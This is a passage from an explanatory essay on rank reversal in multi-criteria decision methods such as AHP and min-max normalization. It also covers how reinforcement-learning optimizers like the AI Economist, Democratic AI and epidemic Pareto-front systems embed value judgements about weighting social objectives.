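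For the teenager's four criteria, λ is about 4.06 and the random average is 0.90, so the ratio is about 0.02. Users should reconsider their answers if the ratio is much above 0.10.

The user then compares the options in the same way under each criterion. In the original version of AHP, the software divides the scores under each criterion by their total so that they sum to 1, multiplies them by the criterion weights, and adds the results for each option. Northwestern came first with 0.387 and Swarthmore second with 0.270.

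### Adding a copy of the winner

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that dividing scores by their total can reverse a ranking. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a version that uses direct scores instead of pairwise comparisons and weights three criteria equally.

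| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result with three options | Result with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | **0.37** |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | **0.47** | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

With three options, the scores under the criteria add up to 11, 11 and 18:

A: (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) ÷ 3 = 0.45

B: (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) ÷ 3 = 0.47

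The copy of B raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27:

A: (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) ÷ 3 = 0.37

B: (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) ÷ 3 = 0.29

B scores 8 points more than A on criterion 1 and 8 points fewer on criterion 2. Without the copy, these differences cancel because the scores on each of these criteria total 11, and B wins by its one extra point on criterion 3. The copy raises the total to 20 on criterion 1 but only to 12 on criterion 2. A point on criterion 1 is then worth 12/20, or 60 percent, of a point on criterion 2, so A's lead on criterion 2 outweighs B's lead on criterion 1.

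The weights stayed equal, but the exchange rates changed. Keeping the original rates would require weights of about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. B would then lead A again, by 0.32 to 0.31.

Adding an option can change the ranking even if the new option isn't a copy of an existing one. In an example from Schoner (1991), *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, A and B tie until someone adds an option that B dominates. A then leads B by 23/60 to 21/60. Schoner also imagines someone who prefers tennis to golf as a summer activity, then discovers hiking and scores it the same as tennis. AHP may now recommend golf, even though this person prefers both tennis and hiking to it.

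### Dyer's criticism and the replies

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) concluded that the method's rankings are "arbitrary". He blamed the assumption that people can weight the criteria without considering the options below them in the hierarchy. As the bus example showed, a weight's meaning can depend on which options are listed. Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, the approach behind the 1986 nuclear waste study, so that weights and scores would refer to the same ranges.

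R. W. Saaty had already defended reversals in 1987 with an investment example. In it, return and low risk have equal weight, and tax-free bonds score 0.54 against 0.46 for securities. Adding savings accounts puts securities ahead of bonds, 0.36 to 0.30, although the comparisons between bonds and securities stay the same. Saaty argued that normalization acts as an extra "structural criterion", which carries information about the other options and changes the weights of the original criteria.

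With this explanation, Saaty concedes the critics' point about the arithmetic. Saaty calculates that normalization turns the equal weights into 0.43 for return and 0.57 for low risk even before savings accounts are added. Adding them changes the weights, in the same units, to about 0.25 and 0.75, although nobody decided that avoiding risk had become so much more important.

In the defenders' best-known example, which Thomas Saaty describes in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, a woman prefers hat A to hat B until the shop assistant finds a second hat A. She then buys B because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. With a weight of 0.4 on style and 0.6 on rareness, A leads by 0.60 to 0.40 before the discovery, and B leads by 0.51 to 0.24 afterwards.

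Her choice is reasonable, but it does not justify what happened to Belton and Gear's options, because no judgement changes in their example. In Saaty's calculation, the hats start out equally rare, and after the discovery B is six times as rare as A. Given that change in her judgement, an additive value model with rareness as an objective could reverse the order too.

In another of Saaty's examples, Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, but their company values Jack more because it badly needs that skill. When it hires John, who can also use computers, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. This reversal makes sense because the company now needs computing skills less. But AHP could reverse their ranking as soon as John was added to the comparison, even if the company never hired him.

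Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas also answered Dyer, in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990). In a passage that Schoner quotes, they accept that standard AHP assumes the weights do not depend on the options. If that assumption is false, they say, analysts should use a version with feedback, in which the options also influence the weights. Schoner replied that the assumption almost never holds. If one house's location is worth four times as much as its size, and another's size is worth more than its location, no fixed ratio between the two criteria suits both. The assumption would hold only if every criterion scored the houses in the same proportions, and then a single criterion would be enough.

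### When a reversal is justified

*Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) analyses a legitimate reversal that Luce and Raiffa described in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak because he doesn't trust the cook. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he takes them as a sign of a good kitchen and switches to steak.

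Zalkind proposes a test based on this difference. When a new option appears, the analyst should let the decision maker revise any earlier judgement. A reversal is justified if the decision maker revises a judgement and the order changes, but not if the software reverses two old options when every judgement has stayed the same. The diner and the woman buying a hat pass the test, while Belton and Gear's example fails it.

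The rule is a good one for public decisions because it leaves a record. A minister who changes her mind after seeing a new option can explain which judgement changed and why, but nobody can give such an explanation if the software makes the change.

### The ideal mode and its limits

Belton and Gear's fix was to divide each score by the best score under that criterion instead of by the total. In their example, the best score is 9 on all three criteria, so A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.70. Adding a copy of B doesn't change these results, because the best scores stay the same. AHP's developers later adopted this method as the "ideal mode". *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) recommends the ideal mode when an option's uniqueness does not matter, and the original "distributive mode" when it does.

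The ideal mode can still reverse a ranking if a new option beats the previous best score on a criterion. Suppose option D scores 12 on criterion 1 and 1 on the others. B's 9 on criterion 1 is now 0.75 of the best, and its overall score falls to 0.62, while A's falls only to 0.66. A overtakes B, although D comes third with 0.41. Saaty and Vargas made a similar objection in 1984.

In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Thomas Saaty suggests keeping the original best scores as the standard and letting options added later score above 1. D would then get 12/9, or 1.33, on criterion 1, and B would stay ahead of A. But if D had been on the list from the start, A would have won. So two agencies with the same four options and the same judgements could choose differently because one of them heard about D later.

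Saaty also describes an "absolute" mode, in which people rate each option against fixed standards such as excellent or poor. He recommends preserving ranks where fairness matters and the agency doesn't control who applies, as in university admissions or hospital treatment. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept fixed scales for some public decisions, though Saaty would let ranks change wherever the decision maker controls the list of options.

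### Other kinds of reversal

Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reviewed 130 articles and distinguished five types of reversal:

1. The order changes when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option.
2. The winner changes when a worse option replaces one that was not winning.
3. Adding or removing an irrelevant option makes the preferences circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
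4. Rankings of smaller groups of options conflict with the ranking of the whole list.
5. The order changes when someone removes a criterion on which all the options are equal.

Of the 130 articles, 99 were about AHP, but rank reversal extends well beyond it. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) lists reports of it in simple weighted sums, in outranking methods such as ELECTRE, and in TOPSIS, which ranks options by their distance from imaginary best and worst options. TOPSIS usually takes both points from the current list, so adding an option with a new extreme value can move them.

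Rank reversal can also occur for reasons other than normalization. Ishizaka and Siraj give a table of comparisons among five options in which someone prefers *b* to *a* by two to one, but the eigenvector method ranks *a* above *b*. Deleting option *e* puts *b* above *a*. The table's consistency ratio is 0.07, low enough to pass the usual check.

Mazurek and Calvo found another problem in a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features for a lunar station. The astronauts said only which of two features was more important, and NASA counted each preference as 2 to 1. In a subset of six features, trash removal ranked above a room table. If every preference counted as 6 to 1 instead, the table ranked higher, even with the same answers. Using the geometric mean of each row instead of the eigenvector prevents this kind of reversal.

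*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 combinations of method and data from published examples to see how common reversals are. Making losing options worse left the winner unchanged in 26 of the 27. Ranking the options in pairs gave circular results in four cases, and in 13 a ranking rebuilt from the pairs differed from the original. The stable winners are reassuring for anyone choosing from a fixed list, but the test never added an option, as an optimizer continually does.

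### An optimizer that keeps finding new extremes

Software that rescales each objective from its lowest figure to its highest is using min-max normalization. For an objective where more is better, the formula is

score = (level − worst level) ÷ (best level − worst level)

*Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) gives this formula with the best and worst levels taken from the options being compared. For an optimizer, those options are the policies it has found so far.

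Suppose a health ministry wants to save both money and lives, and gives the two objectives equal weight. Its search for policies has found R, P and Q, and then finds a fourth, S.

| Policy | Savings ($ million) | Lives saved | Score before S | Score after S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P | 60 | 20 | **0.58** | 0.67 |
| Q | 40 | 30 | 0.50 | **0.76** |
| S | 0 | 31 | | 0.50 |

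Before S, savings run from 40 to 70 and lives from 10 to 30:

P: ½ × 20/30 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.58

Q: ½ × 0/30 + ½ × 20/20 = 0.50

S stretches the savings range from 30 to 70 but the lives range only from 20 to 21:

P: ½ × 60/70 + ½ × 10/21 = 0.67

Q: ½ × 40/70 + ½ × 20/21 = 0.76

With equal weights, $30 million is worth 20 lives, or $1.5 million a life, before S is added. Afterwards, $70 million is worth 21 lives, or $3.33 million a life. Q saves ten more lives than P but $20 million less, so choosing Q means giving up $2 million for each extra life. The ministry therefore switches from P to Q when the implied value of a life rises above $2 million.

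Discarding dominated policies would not have removed S, which is on the Pareto front because it saves the most lives, even though it gives up $40 million compared with Q to save one more person. A thorough search will look for such extremes. If two runs of the same program used the same weights, one could recommend P and the other Q only because one stopped before finding S.

If the program takes its worst levels from every policy it has tried, even a useless policy can cause a reversal. A policy that saves 10 lives and no money is no better than R, P or Q on either objective, yet adding it to those three puts Q ahead of P by 0.79 to 0.68. *PEJWAK* (2026) tests for this effect by adding options that cannot outperform any of the originals. It also notes that changing the bounds makes a reversal possible but does not guarantee one.

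### Fixing the ranges, and what that costs

The ministry can prevent these reversals by using global scales, whose endpoints it chooses before the search. Suppose it sets the savings scale at $0 to $80 million and the lives scale at 0 to 50. With equal weights, one life then counts as much as $1.6 million in savings, and P leads Q by 0.58 to 0.55 whether or not the search finds S. *PEJWAK* proves that, under its own scoring method, adding an option cannot change the scores of the others if the weights and bounds do not depend on which options are listed.

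Stable ranges can still be wrong. If savings range from 0 to $100 million and lives from 0 to 40, equal weights value a life at $2.5 million, and Q wins by 0.58 to 0.55. The official who picks the ranges therefore determines which policy wins, unless someone then sets the weights for those ranges, for example by swing weighting.

The ministry may also not know how far its scales should extend. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, point out that when a new policy falls beyond the end of a scale, discarding it might lose a good policy, but extending the scale brings back the risk of reversal. Very wide scales cause trouble too. If marks can run from 0 to 100 but actual marks run from 15 to 40, a 35 may be excellent and still look poor. In an additive model, correct weights would compensate for the width, but to set them, people would have to value improvements far larger than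 any available policy offers.

Costa and colleagues suggest that the decision maker set a minimum level, below which options are removed before scoring, and a desired level, above which extra performance adds nothing to the score. A minimum of $20 million in savings would remove S. The desired level is harder to accept when the objective is saving lives. If the ministry set it at 30, an option that saved a thirty-first person at no extra cost would score no higher than one that saved 30.

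If the value functions are straight lines, the ministry can avoid ranges by stating the exchange rate directly. At $1.5 million a life, P is worth $90 million and Q $85 million, and including S, worth $46.5 million, changes neither figure. At $3 million a life, Q ranks first. This approach is politically harder because the ministry has to name a price for a life, which equal weights would have left implicit.

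Showing ministers the whole front also avoids the problem, because rescaling an objective never changes which policies dominate which. R, P and Q all stay on the front after S is added. But if the program also uses min-max scores to highlight a "best compromise", adding S will still move the highlight from P to Q.

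## Tax rules learned by AI from a fixed social objective

Fixing the tradeoff between goals before a search keeps the optimizer's target the same whatever the search finds. An early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce and Harvard developed between 2020 and 2022. It looked for the income tax rates that gave a simulated economy the highest score on a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's situation into one number. This formula combined equality with total income and had no explicit weights.

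### Training the workers and the planner together

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, simulate an economy of four or ten workers on a grid. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, earning between 10 and 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers share the revenue equally.

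Both the workers and the planner use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A worker's reward rises with coins and falls with effort. The planner's reward is the improvement in the social welfare function. Training therefore has two levels, with the workers learning what is best for them under the current taxes and the planner learning which taxes give the best result once the workers have responded.

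This is unstable because each side keeps changing while the other is adapting to it. Workers who face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn anything may simply learn to do nothing. The researchers dealt with this in stages:

1. The workers trained without taxes, while the cost of effort rose gradually.
2. The researchers introduced taxes under a cap that started low and rose.
3. The planner at first set nearly random rates, so the workers learned to respond to many different tax schedules.
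4. The planner then began to optimize.

The workers developed some realistic habits. Those with little building skill sold materials to more skilled builders, and high earners moved income from one year to another to pay less tax.

### The objective and the reported gain

The planner's main objective was

score = equality × total income

where

equality = 1 − Gini × N ÷ (N − 1)

The Gini index measures inequality by adding up the differences between every worker's coins and every other worker's, then dividing by 2N times the total number of coins, where N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

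Zheng and colleagues also trained planners to maximize a sum of the workers' utilities, weighted in inverse proportion to income, so a worker with 10 coins gets four times the weight of one with 40. They call this objective "utilitarian", although utilitarians usually weight everyone equally.

The main rival was a tax formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a preprint also titled *The AI Economist*, give it as

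tax rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and a describes how quickly the number of earners falls at higher incomes. G is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people above a given income, compared with an average of 1, and anyone who uses the formula has to state this value judgement explicitly. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.5, a G of 0.4 gives a tax rate of 44 percent and a G of 0 gives 57 percent.

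In a simple economy where each worker makes only one decision, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the Saez formula. In the larger economy, it outperformed the formula. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the work, reported a 16 percent gain over Saez on equality times total income. The published version reports gains of 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. On the weighted sum of utilities, the gains were 8 and 2 percent, respectively.

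The researchers favored the Saez formula by giving it whichever elasticity worked best. But they scored it on equality times total income, while the formula maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. The gains of 8 and 2 percent are therefore a fairer comparison. The 2020 version also tested the taxes on people recruited online, who played a form of the game for money. In that test, the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times total income, and better on welfare weighted towards low earners.

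### The weights inside a product

Suppose two tax policies give four workers these incomes. The last column is the equally weighted sum of equality and total income, with total income divided by a fixed maximum of 120 coins to give a score between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Incomes | Equality | Total | Equality × total | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 5, 10, 25, 80 | 0.33 | 120 | 40 | **0.67** |
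| High tax | 8, 12, 18, 34 | 0.61 | 72 | **44** | 0.61 |

Multiplying the two objectives selects the high tax and adding them selects the low tax, although both formulas seem to treat the objectives evenly. Someone who disliked the result of adding could ask for a weight of 0.6 on equality, which would put the high tax first. The product also weights equality, through an unwritten exponent of 1, and lowering that exponent to 0.8 would put the low tax first.

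The product also contains a weight for each person. With four workers, some algebra turns it into

score = 2 × poorest + 1.33 × second + 0.67 × third + 0 × richest

For the low tax this is 10 + 13.3 + 16.7 + 0 = 40, the same as before. An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the score, because the gain in total income cancels the loss of equality. Few readers would infer such a strong egalitarian position from the phrase "equality times productivity". The formula also leaves out effort, so a policy that made everyone work far longer for slightly more coins would score higher if equality stayed the same.

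Multiplying has one advantage over adding rescaled scores. Changing the units of income multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and the search needs no ranges to rescale the scores.

The choice of objective also affected the experimental results. The Saez tax always scored higher than a simplified US federal income tax on the weighted sum of utilities, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality multiplied by total income, especially with ten workers. The planner's taxes were similar under both objectives with four workers but differed with ten.

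### Criticisms of the simulated economy

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. Their simulated economy has few workers and uses no real-world data. They could not give an intuitive explanation of the planner's taxes, which in one setting were highest for middle incomes and lowest for the brackets on either side. A finance minister would have trouble defending such a schedule to voters even if the simulation were accurate.

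Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the original study produced marginal rates above 50 percent at every income and up to 80 percent for lower incomes, which they consider unlikely to be politically acceptable. They also doubt that simulated workers behave enough like people, who rely on rules of thumb and dislike losses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare function and on workers responding only in ways the model allows, which did not include hiding income or moving to a country with lower taxes.

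Later researchers have applied the approach to pandemic restrictions, online marketplaces and wage setting. More realistic models would make the predictions more useful, but someone would still have to decide whether to multiply equality by income. Another group tried to avoid choosing a formula by training an AI system to win votes.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or less. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. A rule then divided the fund.

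The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, compared their system with three rules from political philosophy. If the rich player gives 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each give both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
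| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Training the AI system directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers collected data from several thousand players and trained neural networks to imitate how they played. They also modelled how people voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most simulated votes against a rival, and tested it on new players. Each person played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

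The AI system's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where the poorer players had 2 coins, it did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers also trained people for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them for each vote they won. The AI system's rule won 62.4 percent of the votes against them.

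The winning rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian principle, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the system no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the rule simple enough to draw as a chart. The rule is much easier to explain to the public than the AI Economist's tax brackets.

### What the vote left undecided

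Koster and colleagues argue that their approach relieves AI researchers of having to choose an objective. It does so only in part, because counting votes is also a social welfare function. It gives each player's vote equal weight, however much or little the player cares about the outcome.

The simulated voters' choices also implied an exchange rate between coins given to richer and poorer players. Each vote depended on what the player received as a multiple of their starting coins, so one extra coin for a player who started with 2 had the same effect as five extra coins for an equally undecided player who started with 10. This resembles the AI Economist's weights, which are inversely proportional to income, but it is better justified because the researchers found the pattern in how people had actually voted.

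The makeup of the electorate also mattered. Poorer players outnumbered the rich one by three to one, a ratio the researchers chose to match plausible income distributions. They acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. That risk was limited in this game because the poorer players needed the rich player's contributions. A second AI system, trained with simulated players who cared only about their own returns, paid most of the fund to the poorer players in unequal games. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost, and 57.2 percent of voters preferred the original system's rule. A minority whose cooperation the majority does not need would not have this protection.

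Finally, a rule's vote share depends on the rule it is up against. To find a strong opponent, the researchers ran a tournament among a family of rules they had designed, including the three in the table, and liberal egalitarian came out strongest. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that starts with a random rule and repeatedly trains a new one to beat the last. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule more popular than strong human-designed ones. With this method, researchers don't need to choose baselines, but they must still decide whom to ask and how to count the votes.

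### A few policies for many welfare functions

If nobody can agree on a welfare function, an optimizer can search under many of them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for a family called the generalized p-means. For N people or groups with benefits x₁ to x_N, the score is

M(p) = [(x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) ÷ N]^(1/p)

The number p sets how much extra attention goes to people who have less. At p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the score is the geometric mean. The two invented tax policies score as follows:

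| p | Low tax | High tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **30.0** | 18.0 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | **17.8** | 15.6 |
| −1 | 11.3 | **13.6** |
| −∞ (worst-off) | 5.0 | **8.0** |

The order changes at a p of about −0.4. Many politicians could say which row of incomes they would rather defend, though few would know whether their own p is above or below this value.

Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. "Nearly optimal" could mean, for example, at least 90 percent of the best possible score. The algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low p, then looks for a higher p up to which that policy is still nearly optimal. It adds the best policy for that higher p to the portfolio and repeats the process until p reaches 1.

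One policy can cover infinitely many values of p because its score never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy scores 18 at p = −2, and the best possible score at p = −1 is 20. For any p between them, the policy scores at least 18 and no policy can score more than 20, so it is guaranteed at least 90 percent of the best possible score across the whole interval without further checks.

The researchers tested the method on three problems: sharing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after an imaginary disaster, choosing which mothers in an Indian health programme should get calls from health workers, and dividing a simulated taxi's time among four routes. For each portfolio, the table shows the lowest share of the best possible score it achieved across the values of p they checked.

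| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

No portfolio needed more than ten policies to get close to 1. In the disaster experiment, five policies picked at random reached only 0.63. The taxi results were less steady, and a portfolio of eight policies scored only 0.87, probably because reinforcement learning does not always find the best policy. In all three experiments the algorithm chose from a fixed set of policies the researchers had prepared, so "best possible" means the best in that set.

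A portfolio contains far fewer policies than the full Pareto fronts that other reinforcement learning methods produce. Kim and colleagues also argue that a front gives no guidance on what its policies mean for social welfare, while each policy in a portfolio is best for a known p. For the health programme, they charted how three policies would affect women of different ages and levels of education, which is more useful to an official than the value of p.

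The portfolio still depends on earlier choices. A p-mean counts every group equally, so splitting one age group into two gives the women in it more influence on the score. It also requires benefits that can be compared across groups. A policy with 90 percent of the best score may treat a particular group much worse than the best policy does, so officials should check each group's results before accepting the shortlist.

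Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, shorten the list without using p. They sort each policy's benefits from lowest to highest and compare the running totals, which are 5, 15, 40 and 120 for the low tax and 8, 20, 38 and 72 for the high tax. Neither tax's totals match or exceed the other's at every step, so both stay on the list. The method would discard a policy that gave two groups 8 and 0 if another gave them 5 and 3. Someone also has to choose a setting that controls how strictly the method applies this test.

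### Who specifies the welfare function

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), the economist Charles Manski says that society specifies the welfare function for such choices, because values determine what counts as social welfare. Researchers specify the possible states of the world, meaning the different sets of facts consistent with the evidence, because science determines what is known about the consequences of each policy.

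Both halves can change which tax scores higher. Suppose workers might be less sensitive to taxes than the earlier example assumed, in which case the high tax would give them 14, 20, 26 and 40 coins, while incomes under the low tax would stay the same. At p = 0, the high tax now beats the low tax by 23.2 to 17.8. A parliament that had settled on p = 0 would still have to decide how to deal with the uncertainty about workers before it could choose a tax.

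Tacchetti and colleagues report that estimates of the optimal tax rate run from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on the assumed elasticity. Manski criticizes researchers for hiding such ranges behind a single prediction, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". An optimizer that reports one best tax schedule from one simulation is open to the same criticism.

The harder problem is that society usually hasn't specified an objective. A tax law passed after parliamentary bargaining does not state a p or a weight for each income. Manski observes that researchers then write "pragmatic" welfare functions, based on guesses about society's values, studies of what people prefer and what is easy to calculate. The product of equality and total income fits this description.

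Researchers could try to infer the missing welfare function from existing taxes, but that would assume present law expresses society's values, even though people may want to change it. They could ask the public, for example by learning weights from people's choices between pairs of options. Or they could follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may legitimately examine the consequences of various value judgements, whether or not they share them. For the AI Economist, that would have meant publishing the best taxes under several welfare functions and assumptions about workers, with the resulting incomes beside each. Elected officials could then choose among them and say which value judgement they had accepted.

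## Epidemic policies presented as a Pareto front

During the COVID-19 pandemic, two groups of researchers built optimizers that left the value judgement to officials, who would see the predicted results of several policies and choose one. Both systems used multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the simulation returns a separate reward for each objective instead of a single overall reward.

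### Weekly restrictions in six Chinese cities

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, used data from six Chinese cities between January and May 2020. A city could have few or no restrictions, a public health emergency response, or "closed-off management", the strictest level. The objectives were to limit new infections and lost economic output, which the researchers estimated from the fall in people's movements since 2019.

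Their method repeats these steps every week:

1. It estimates how fast the disease spreads under each level of restriction. It starts with figures from the SARS epidemic and updates them with data from all six cities.
2. For a given weight ω, it searches for the policy with the lowest expected total of infections + ω × economic loss.
3. It repeats the search for a range of other weights.
4. It simulates each resulting policy many times and shows officials the likely infections and economic losses, with bands for uncertainty.
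5. Officials choose a policy and apply the restrictions it recommends for that week.

The policies can be very simple, such as tightening restrictions when 50 people are infectious and again at 500. The researchers also tried neural networks, which did slightly better in some cases.

ω directly sets how many infections are as bad as one unit of economic loss, so finding a more extreme policy can't change its meaning.

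In simulations, the method generally did better than simpler rules, such as keeping restrictions until a city had gone several days without a case. The method had an advantage because the simulated epidemics followed the same kind of model that it used for planning, but it still did well when the researchers generated epidemics with a somewhat different model. Among the strict rules, acting earlier reduced both infections and economic losses, so delay was a mistake regardless of how the two were weighted.

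Wan and colleagues considered the final choice among policies "arguably beyond the scope of data-driven methods", and suggested leaving it to a committee or a public vote.

### Leaving lockdown in Belgium

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, studied how Belgium could have left its first lockdown. They used an epidemic model with ten age groups that had informed Belgian policymakers. For each week from 4 May to 31 August 2020, their software chose what share of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow. Its two objectives were to limit hospitalizations (infections in another version) and to limit the "social burden", measured by the number of contacts people missed.

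Instead of searching again for every weight, they adapted Pareto Conditioned Networks, the method from Reymond and colleagues' earlier paper of that name. It trains one neural network to aim for whatever combination of results someone requests:

1. The software runs the simulation with random restrictions.
2. For each simulated week, it records the state of the epidemic, the number of weeks left, the restrictions it applied, and the hospitalizations and missed contacts from then until the end.
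3. The network learns to predict the restrictions from the other records.
4. The software asks the network for better results than it has achieved so far, varies the restrictions slightly at random, and records what happens.
5. It keeps the runs that cover different parts of the front, retrains the network and repeats the process.

Suppose an official then picks a point with 15,000 hospitalizations and 300 missed contacts per person. Each week, the network subtracts the totals so far from these targets and sets restrictions to meet the remainder.

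The researchers compared the results with 100 policies that kept restrictions constant. The learned front dominated almost all of them, and policies in the middle of the front led to more than 20,000 fewer hospitalizations for the same number of missed contacts. The learned policies should beat constant ones because they can react to the epidemic, so the size of the gain is more informative than the win. At the strict end of the front, where the only goal was to minimize hospitalizations, each person missed more than a thousand contacts over four months.

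### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies have these scores, where higher is better and w is the weight on health:

| Policy | Health | Economy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Partial reopening | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full reopening | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Neither of the other policies dominates partial reopening, but it never has the highest weighted score. It always scores 4, while lockdown scores at least 5 if w is 0.5 or more, and full reopening scores at least 5 if w is 0.5 or less. If partial reopening scored 6 on both objectives, it would have the highest weighted score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

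Tossing a coin between lockdown and full reopening gives an average of 5 on each objective, which is better than partial reopening's 4 and 4. A government willing to toss the coin has no reason to choose partial reopening, so it doesn't matter that the weighted sum misses it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may include random choices, but can miss some if they may not. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes the geometry behind this. When random choices are allowed, the front lies on the surface of a shape with flat faces and no dents, and the corners of that shape are policies without randomness.

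But the average can mislead when a government makes a decision only once. After the coin toss, the country gets 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, never 5 and 5, so a government that wants to avoid disaster on either objective can sensibly prefer a certain 4 and 4. The earlier paper by Reymond and colleagues gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, whose operator would not want a policy that might drain the reservoir onto nearby towns, even if its average result were optimal. Wan and colleagues excluded random policies because governments may be unable to assign restrictions by lottery.

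Alternating between lockdown and reopening would not reliably produce the average of their outcomes either, because infections from the open weeks carry over into the closed ones. Mixing is easier to defend for small, repeated decisions, such as which travellers to test at a border, because the results average out over thousands of people.

A government that can't mix policies needs another way to find the compromise. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each policy falls short of the best possible result on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for both lockdown and full reopening but 6 for partial reopening, so the method selects partial reopening.

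Pareto Conditioned Networks can also find such compromises, because they target outcomes directly. Reymond and colleagues criticized the Chinese study for using weighted sums, but they tested their own method only against constant restrictions. It is therefore still unclear how many useful epidemic policies a weighted sum misses in practice.

### Epidemic optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems still combine everything into one score. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for infectious disease control and warns that preset weights can hide other good compromises. One paper it describes gave a weight of 1.0 to each infection and to each day of lockdown in a region, and 2.5 to each death. If these weights apply to raw counts, a death counts only as much as two and a half infections. Another paper made its judgement easier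 to dispute by testing three prices for a year of healthy life: $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000.

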